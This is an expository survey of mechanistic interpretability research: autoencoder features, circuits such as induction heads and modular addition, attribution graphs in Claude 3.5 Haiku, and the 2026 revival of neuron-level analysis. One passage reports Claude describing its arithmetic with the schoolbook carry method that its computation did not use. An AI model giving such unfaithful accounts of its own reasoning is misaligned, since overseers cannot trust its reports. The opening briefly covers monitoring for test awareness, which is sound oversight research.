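Researchers still use autoencoders for exploration. Google DeepMind itself released a new collection, Gemma Scope 2, later in 2025. Anthropic uses autoencoders to investigate conversations in which a model behaved worryingly. Researchers look for features active in the conversation, such as those for distress or test awareness, and can then use them to monitor other conversations. Researchers have also used such features in audits. A related method, the transcoder, predicts a layer's output from its input and is now a common tool for tracing circuits.

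Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in the same collection as the colour experiments by Goel and colleagues, describe two practical problems with this work. Even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many of the features concern only syntax or the exact choice of words. To address these problems, they average the residual stream over a whole turn of the conversation and train an autoencoder on these averages.

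In one test, a small Qwen model was asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. It answered 95, but the right answer is 88. The strongest features of an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the new one concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Another language model judged the new features to be the better description of a turn 77% of the time. But they were less useful for picking out the right turn from ten candidates, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for the ordinary features, which often included specific words from the turn. Averaging therefore makes it easier to tell what kind of thing happened, but loses the detail needed to find out where.

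### Days of the week and characters in a line

In both the toy model and the sparse autoencoder, a feature is a straight line, and a point further from zero means more of the same thing. Some properties don't fit this description. If the days of the week lay in order along a line, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends, even though Monday follows Sunday.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. They discovered this by grouping related autoencoder features in GPT-2 and looking at the activations that each group reconstructs. The months form a circle too. When they moved the activations around the circle in two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday changed accordingly.

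The difference matters for steering. Seven equally spaced days on a circle are 51.4 degrees apart, so with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), and the vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding this vector to Monday once gives Tuesday, and adding it twice gives a point outside the circle, closest in direction to Wednesday. Every further addition also gives a point closest in direction to Wednesday, because the points continue along a straight line. To get to Thursday, the model has to rotate the vector, which no fixed steering vector can do.

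A circle lies in a plane, so the model could be described as having two linear features, with the day depending on both. Elhage and colleagues had already observed that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature. Othello-GPT's board representation, for example, looked nonlinear until Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs. However, relabelling cannot turn a circle into seven independent directions without losing the order of the days. An autoencoder could reconstruct the activations well by giving each day its own feature, but reading those features one at a time would not reveal that they form a circle.

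Karpathy and colleagues (2015) found a single unit in a recurrent network that tracked the position in a line of text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the same thing. Its representation of the character count also varies continuously, but along a curve that bends through about six dimensions instead of along a single dimension. The curve is longer than a straight line that fits in the same space, so it can separate neighbouring counts, such as 40 and 41, whose vectors would be almost identical on the line. Attention heads then rotate the curve for the current count relative to the one for the line's width to determine how much room is left for the next word.

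Each autoencoder feature for this count responds to a range of positions in the line, and the ranges overlap. The combination of active features therefore narrows down the count more than any single feature does, as in the coarse coding that Hinton and colleagues described in 1986.

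## Reconstructing the algorithms networks learn

Even a good list of a network's features doesn't show how the network computes one from another. To find this out, researchers look for a circuit, a set of connected components that together do an identifiable job. Weights between hidden units had been hard to interpret because researchers didn't know what the units at either end responded to. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) first worked out what the neurons in successive layers of InceptionV1, an image network, respond to. They could then interpret the weights between those neurons as describing how curves, wheels or dogs' heads fit together.

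### Curve detectors, rebuilt by hand

Their best example was a family of ten neurons that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each preferring a different orientation. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested the family with computer-drawn curves, some of which activated a neuron 24 standard deviations above its average. When they rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, that neuron gradually switched off and the next one in the family switched on. Strong activations are rare, so Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images from across one neuron's activation range, without seeing the activations. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activation. Many of the other images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

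Each of these neurons gets its input mainly from detectors for lines and simpler curves in the previous layer. A detector for an arch, for example, has positive weights from detectors for rising lines at the left of its patch, horizontal lines at the top and falling lines at the right. Its weights from detectors for the opposite orientation are negative. The next neuron in the family has nearly the same weight pattern, slightly rotated, so most of the explanation for one neuron also covers the other nine.

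The researchers then tried to build the circuit themselves. Olah (2020) describes in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* how they wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, ending in curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (2021) compares the handmade neurons with the learned ones on drawn curves and finds similar responses across a range of radii and orientations. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, according to Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, which also notes that the handmade version handled colours and textures less well.

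This is a demanding test, because a serious mistake about any of the five layers would probably have spoiled the result. It shows that the algorithm the researchers described can detect curves. The trouble with colours and textures suggests that the trained network also does something they did not describe.

The work was slow. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. Olah reported in 2020 that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. Polysemantic neurons were a particular obstacle, since a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each could represent any of 25 connections. For example, a neuron that detected only cars fed into several neurons in the next layer that mainly detected dogs.

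### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues found a circuit in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP neurons. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just reached another "Mrs". At "Dursley", a head in the first layer attended to the previous token and added information to the residual stream that "Mrs" came before. At the second "Mrs", a head in the second layer, called the induction head, computes a query that matches positions preceded by "Mrs". The key at "Dursley" contains that information, so the induction head attends there and copies "Dursley" forward, raising its score as the next token.

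The circuit doesn't depend on which words tend to go together, so Elhage and colleagues tested it on a sequence of random tokens repeated in the same order, where knowledge of English is useless. The heads still attended to the right tokens.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability as the difference in average loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with at least two layers, the difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short phase early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads appeared in the same phase.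 The models also got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage from *Harry Potter*, because they now expected "Dursley" to follow "Mrs" again.

Two things that happen together may share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. An induction head needs two layers only because its key must depend on the previous token. They let each head mix in the previous position's key directly:

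new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they hardly did otherwise, and deeper models developed it earlier. In small models without MLP neurons, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations and at most 15 training snapshots for the largest models, and they described their evidence for those models as correlational.

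Later work has mostly supported the account of how the heads form. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a similar jump on a small task with five possible labels, two of which appeared in each prompt. The network first learned to guess between those two, then suddenly reached 99.99% accuracy as induction heads formed. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe how researchers froze chosen activations during training to separate the circuit into three parts.

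The claim about large models has held up less well. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion weights. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts with ten examples of a task, then inserted that average into prompts with the example answers shuffled. If this made the right answer more likely, the head carried information about the task.

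Few heads were both induction heads and function-vector heads, but heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other. Removing induction heads therefore also removed some heads that worked partly as function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights reduced accuracy on new tasks about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy a lot.

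Part of the disagreement comes from how in-context learning was measured. Induction heads did affect the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, but that difference is weak evidence of whether a model can learn a task from ten examples. The two kinds of head are also linked in training, since many function-vector heads began as induction heads and the reverse did not occur. The algorithm that Elhage and colleagues described is still right, but it accounts for less of what large models do than Olsson and colleagues had hoped.

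### Adding on a clock face

The most complete reconstruction in a transformer is for modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 113-hour clock, 60 + 70 gives 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all the training sums right but almost all the others wrong. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

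The network places each number on a circle. At frequency k, adding 1 means turning by an angle of w = 2πk/113, so the number a corresponds to the angle wa. The embedding gives the sine and cosine of this angle, and the attention and MLP layers combine the angles of the two inputs:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output weights then turn back by each possible answer c:

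cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the last step needs only a weighted sum. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so the angle w(a + b − c) is a whole number of full turns and its cosine is 1, the largest possible value. Every other c gives less than 1 because, with 113 prime, only multiples of 113 produce whole turns.

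One frequency would be a poor guide, though, because some wrong answers come very close. This network used five. For 60 + 70, if all five had equal weight, the scores of the right answer and one wrong answer would be:

| Frequency | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for 17 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Score for 25 (wrong) | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |

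At frequency 14, the two answers are almost tied. The other four frequencies separate them, because only the right answer gets the maximum from all five.

Nanda and colleagues checked the account at several points in the network. Sines and cosines of w(a + b) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the MLP activations along the directions that the output weights read. A sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the final scores, and replacing the scores with this sum slightly improved the predictions. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. Few accounts of any trained network have passed such tests, but the formula is still an idealisation because it leaves 5% of the variance in the scores unexplained.

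Because they knew the algorithm, they could track its development during training. They computed the loss with only the five frequencies kept, to test the algorithm by itself, and with only those five removed, to test the network without it. The first loss began to fall long before accuracy on unseen sums rose. The network first memorised the training sums, then built the general algorithm while the memorised answers still interfered with it. Accuracy jumped only when weight decay, the kind of steady shrinking of weights that Hinton had applied to his family trees network, removed the memorised answers, and without weight decay it did not jump.

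A network could therefore contain most of an ability before any test reveals it. But researchers could measure this progress only once they knew the finished algorithm, because they couldn't tell which five frequencies to track until the network had learned them.

Other networks solve the same task somewhat differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how changing the training settings can lead to a different mechanism, and how networks without attention use many more frequencies. It proposes a more abstract algorithm that would cover these variants. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that does modular addition on pictures.

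Modular multiplication seemed to be an exception, because networks that had learned it appeared to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the order in which researchers had arranged the numbers. On a clock with 7 hours, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 is the second power and 6 is the third. Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore gives the fifth power, because 2 + 3 = 5. The fifth power is 5, which matches the direct calculation, 12 − 7 = 5. With the numbers in the order of these powers, only a few frequencies stand out, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents on a clock.

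### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

Each of these networks learned a single artificial task or was too small to learn much else. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small, a general language model, uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The circuit they found has 26 attention heads, which in effect find all the names, rule out the one that occurs twice and output the other.

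At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads also detect the repetition with help from previous-token heads. Subject-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where they make name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it. Negative name movers lower the score of the right answer, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident, and backup name movers become important if the main ones fail.

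To measure the circuit's faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences. In the intact model, "Mary" scored on average 3.56 higher than "John". The circuit alone kept 87% of this difference.

A circuit can pass this test even if it leaves out components that matter only when others fail. Removing the three main name movers from the full model, for instance, lowered the difference by only about 5%, because the backups took over. A circuit without the backups would have collapsed. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness by removing the same set of heads K from both the circuit C and the full model M:

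incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

F is the average difference between the scores for the two names. The result was small for most sets of heads, but a deliberate search found some sets with large results, so the circuit was incomplete.

Later studies weakened the result further. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that faithfulness scores change a great deal with small choices in method, such as whether to ablate whole heads or only the connections between them. A figure like 87% therefore depends partly on how the test is run. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the model on sentences in which both names occur twice. An algorithm that rules out the repeated name should fail on these sentences, but the model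 still did well, using the same heads. Wang and colleagues seem to have found the right components but described the algorithm too simply.

Finding circuits by hand had also taken a great deal of work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated part of it in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm works backwards from the output through the connections between components, replacing what each one carries with its value from a contrasting prompt. If the output hardly changes, the algorithm permanently removes the connection. On a task where GPT-2 small has to pick a later year, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand. Barez and colleagues compare such work to the extraction of automata from recurrent networks in the 1990s. Those automata had states and rules, however, while researchers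 still have to explain what the 68 connections carry.

### From components to features

Circuits made of whole heads and layers are too coarse for a large model, where each component does many things. Sparse autoencoders offer finer parts, but a feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it through thousands of neurons, and the size of the effect depends on what else is active. Transcoders get around this problem. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained them to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, with only a few features active at a time. A transcoder can then stand in for the layer, and its features connect to one another directly:

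contribution of feature i to feature j = strength of i × (direction i writes · direction j reads)

Suppose a feature for Dallas has a strength of 2 and writes the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a later feature for Texas reads the direction (1, 0.5). The dot product of the two directions is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so the Dallas feature contributes 2 × 1 = 2 to the Texas feature.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a version of the transcoder in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the output of every later MLP layer. This avoids long chains of features that only pass the same information along. When they replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer research model with it, the model's top prediction stayed the same in only about half of cases.

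They therefore built a separate replacement for each prompt. It keeps the attention shares from the original run and adds a correction wherever the transcoder's output is wrong, so the replacement's output matches the real model's exactly. With attention fixed, every feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, input tokens and corrections. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. The researchers delete the weak arrows, group similar features by hand and then test the resulting explanation by changing the features in the real model.

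### Four traces in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The model had therefore worked out the state as a separate step. The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the answer came partly from two-step reasoning and partly from something more like association.

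The second trace concerned rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the line ended in "habit", and the words leading up to it changed as well. This is good evidence that the model planned the rhyme in advance rather than looking for one only at the end of the line.

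Another set of graphs concerned made-up answers. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that represent being unable to answer are active by default when someone asks the assistant a question, but features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, and declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers activated the familiarity features for Batkin, the model answered that he plays chess.

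The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named the AlexNet paper, which Karpathy didn't write. Recognizing his name had apparently suppressed the default refusal, even though the model could not recall any of his papers. This explains one kind of hallucination, in which the model recognizes a name but hasn't learned the requested fact, but it doesn't explain mistakes about subjects the model has learned well.

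The last example was 36 + 59. One group of features estimated the total as in the low nineties. Another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Only one of any ten consecutive whole numbers ends in 5, so combining the last digit with the rough estimate was enough to give 95. The second calculation is addition modulo 10. Nanda and colleagues had found rotations in a network that did modular addition, but this model used features that work like entries in an addition table.

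When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This account was plausible and mathematically correct, but it was not faithful to the model's computation, because nothing in the graph resembled carrying. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had learned to do addition separately, through training that required correct sums.

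### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. The model's computation may be unusually tidy on those prompts, so the examples may not represent how it works in general.

Some of the failures have known causes. Every graph includes the corrections, which stand for computation that nobody has explained. If much of the answer depends on them, the graph can't trace it any further. Fixing the attention shares hides why the model attended to some words more than others, which is a serious gap for any task that depends mainly on finding the right earlier word. An induction head, for instance, would appear only as an arrow from the copied token. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues,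 2025) addressed this gap by dividing each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key.

A graph also shows little about inactive features, even if the answer depended on them being inactive. And because a transcoder is trained only to match a layer's output, it may compute that output differently than the layer does. Interventions in the real model are the best check for this, but they usually change groups of features by large amounts.

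The modular-addition formula covers all 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can check every one. The indirect-object circuit covers sentences built on a few templates. An attribution graph covers a single prompt, and the model could answer another question about Texas by a different path. This narrowing is roughly what one would expect from Lillicrap and Kording's 2019 argument, since clock arithmetic has a short description and general knowledge does not. Researchers have mostly yet to turn many graphs into an account of how a model answers a whole class of questions.

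### Training models to have simple circuits

In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself easier to understand. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily take part in many computations at once. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then deleted as much of the model as they could while keeping its ability to do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

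One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the model's circuit for this task, one MLP neuron detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head in a later layer then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit is small enough to draw in full. When the researchers removed the circuit, the model failed at the task.

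To close the right number of brackets in a nested list, the model uses a circuit that estimates depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Longer text dilutes this average. Two open brackets among 40 tokens average 0.05, while one among 10 averages 0.1, so the circuit can estimate a lower depth for a long nested list than for a short flat one. The researchers correctly predicted that long lists would cause the model to make errors, one of the few results in this field where a circuit was used to predict a failure that nobody had yet observed.

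Gao and colleagues estimated that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so nobody could train a leading language model this way. They also trained small networks, called bridges, to translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an ordinary one. By changing a feature in the sparse model and translating the result, they could sometimes change the ordinary model's behaviour in the expected way.

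## The renewed case for neurons in 2026

Transcoders and weight-sparse transformers are both ways around the obstacle that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misjudged this obstacle and could mostly go back to studying neurons directly. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the opposite view, first in *Zoom In* and then by starting OpenAI's project to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Only about 1.7% of those neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Cammarata calls the new essay informal and a working hypothesis, but other researchers published related results that year.

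### A second look at InceptionV1

In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. Cammarata trained new versions with architectural changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. The new versions had the same size and training data as the original, but 99% to 100% of their last-layer neurons were easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories instead of mixing more unrelated things. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. If networks mix unrelated things because they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have been the most mixed.

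This is the strongest evidence in the essay, because it shows that having too few neurons did not make a confusing last layer inevitable. The percentages depend on what a rater accepts as interpretable, but the difference from the original network is large.

The essay also reinterprets the best-known example of superposition, the car detector in InceptionV1 that feeds into several dog detectors. Olah and Cammarata had taken this to mean that the network was storing the car signal in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back out, but Cammarata now reports that no later neurons read that combination. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

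The toy models still show that a network can learn superposition, so losing this example only weakens the evidence that real networks do. The "social security" neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in a language model may be a better example, since researchers can identify the phrase from the sum of three mixed neurons. But this doesn't show that a later layer uses that sum.

### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

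Cammarata attributes most neurons with several triggers to recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron starts with one pattern and extends to related ones, then to patterns related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training could reasonably call its triggers unrelated.

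Researchers can test this explanation against superposition by watching networks train. If a network combines features only because they rarely occur together, the combinations should be arbitrary, but if neurons generalise recursively, each new trigger should be close to one the neuron already had. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret, and found that they had gained new triggers close to their existing ones.

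The estimates for language models treat the two signs of a neuron's activation separately. A ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number, but many recent models use gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums of the residual stream x:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so the first factor works as a gate. If g · x is 2, the gate's value is 1.76, and the activation is about 5.3 when u · x is 3 and −5.3 when u · x is −3. If g · x is −2, the gate's value is only −0.24, and the same two values of u · x give activations of about −0.7 and 0.7. A positive activation adds the neuron's output vector to the stream, and a negative one subtracts it. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles.

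From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata warns that these figures depend on several choices, including how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, one neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected to Trump. Another responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. The *Titanic* neuron also seemed to respond to unrelated text, but in many of those cases the next word was "boat". The analysis tool had not revealed this because it used only the preceding text.

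It's hard to say why the estimate rose from 1.7% to 90%, because the models, the tools and the standard for success all changed. Applying the new tools to GPT-2 XL would help separate these causes. Treating the signs separately also raises the figure, because a neuron with one role for each sign would otherwise count as having two roles.

### Sparsity, modes and descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, reports experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer divides most of its MLP neurons into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token.

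The first experiment measured how many neurons matter at once. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and set the rest to zero. Removing the weakest 92.2% of these activations raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, the probability of the right token would typically fall by about 6%, for example from 0.50 to 0.47. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on the strongest activations, but this doesn't show that the neurons are interpretable, because a network with no interpretable neurons could give the same result.

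In the second experiment, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier components activate each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. These modes are better evidence of a neuron's meaning than a list of the texts that activate it most, because the model may use the neuron in the same computation for texts on different topics.

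In the third experiment, AI agents studied each neuron and wrote a description of it. Given only the description, a judge model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

Random text is an easy comparison because almost any passage about an American state would stand out from it. A judge could therefore do well with a description that failed to distinguish Colorado from Utah. A judge that is highly accurate in such a test can also raise many false alarms in ordinary use. Suppose a neuron activates strongly in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right about 95% of the passages that activate it and 95% of those that don't. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but also 4,995 that don't.

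Two other tests were harder. In one, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation on every token where the activation was strong. Putting the simulated values into the network repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. Unlike the correlation score that OpenAI used in 2023, this test measures whether a description captures the variation that affects the network's output.

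In the other test, a model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This is a language version of feature visualisation and, like the original, it confirms one trigger without ruling out others. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

### Circuits made of neurons

A useful description of single neurons should also let researchers trace a computation through them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), at Transluce and Stanford, had already tried this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B.

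Arora and colleagues first corrected a flaw in earlier comparisons, which had treated the coordinates of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream as "neurons". They instead used the activations of the neurons themselves, which have a special status that those coordinates lack.

The main task was subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". As in the study of indirect objects in GPT-2 small, the researchers measured faithfulness by replacing everything outside the circuit with its average activation and checking how much of the difference between the scores for the right and wrong verbs remained. They set zero at the difference that remained when everything was replaced in this way. They also removed the circuit and left everything else intact. Almost none of the difference should remain in this test.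 If more does, other components can also do the task.

Using the activations instead of the output vector made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder features did. Arora and colleagues then removed this difference by scoring the neurons with RelP, the relevance-based method that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had tested against patching. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests.

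The connections were less sparse. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, reaching 80% faithfulness took about 100,000 connections, far too many for anyone to read. The method also treats attention shares as fixed, which has the same drawback as in the attribution graphs for Claude.

Arora and colleagues also tested a chat version of the model on the Dallas question from Anthropic's work. Their algorithm found 257 important neurons, and they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the six groups expected from the earlier study: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing each of the other groups, except "state", also changed the top answer in the expected way.

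The researchers multiplied the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron by values from 0 to 2 on 50 similar questions. This was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them.

It's impressive that a different model and a different unit of analysis produced such similar groups. But the researchers knew which groups to look for, and the 23 neurons are less than a tenth of those the algorithm found. Some neurons also fit their group's name only loosely. One in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words that end in "un".

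### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most earlier studies judged a neuron by what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, instead examined the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, a method that lists the words an internal state makes a model more likely to say.

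One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates both on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to output "John", but an automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. The activations are negative, so a study of only positive activations would have missed this effect.

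Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The result doesn't rule out a neuron contributing one concept in one text and another in the next.

The researchers also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the vectors kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which suggests that neurons in different layers can be compared directly. Facts were more spread out, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so a distributed representation can still have readable parts.

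*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a reason for caution about reading fixed vectors in this way. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model for four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied, and found pairs of vectors that each worked for one task but together steered for an unrelated one. The same output vector can therefore have different effects, depending on its strength and on what else is in the residual stream. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they don't show that neurons normally behave this way.

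*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for a concept using the neurons' descriptions, top-activating texts and output vectors, without labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors.

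Neurons did worse than trained probes at detection, as sparse autoencoders did, but neurons are already part of the model, so using them doesn't require training a second network. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to study models that had been through "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

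### Principal components and learned dictionaries

Other studies found that combinations of neurons are better units of analysis than individual neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. In the first fully connected layer, accounting for 80% of the variance took 42 components but 2,782 neurons.

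That comparison could hardly have favoured neurons, because principal component analysis chooses directions that capture as much variance as possible. A rare feature may also add little variance but still matter when it is present. The other tests are more informative. Dey and colleagues ablated components and neurons in order of their variance and measured how well AlexNet still recognised objects. Ablating the leading components strongly affected its performance, and people in a user study found these components significantly more interpretable than the leading neurons.

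This is compatible with the result from Network Dissection, which found that rotating AlexNet's activation space greatly reduced the number of recognisable concepts. Zhou and colleagues also found that larger rotations reduced the number further. These experiments used random rotations, while principal components are combinations chosen to fit the data, so neurons can be better than random directions and still be worse than well-chosen ones.

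Online experiments with human participants also favoured combinations. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) collected 16,835 responses from 481 people about two image networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine contrasting images, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. The choice should be easy if the first nine share a clear pattern.

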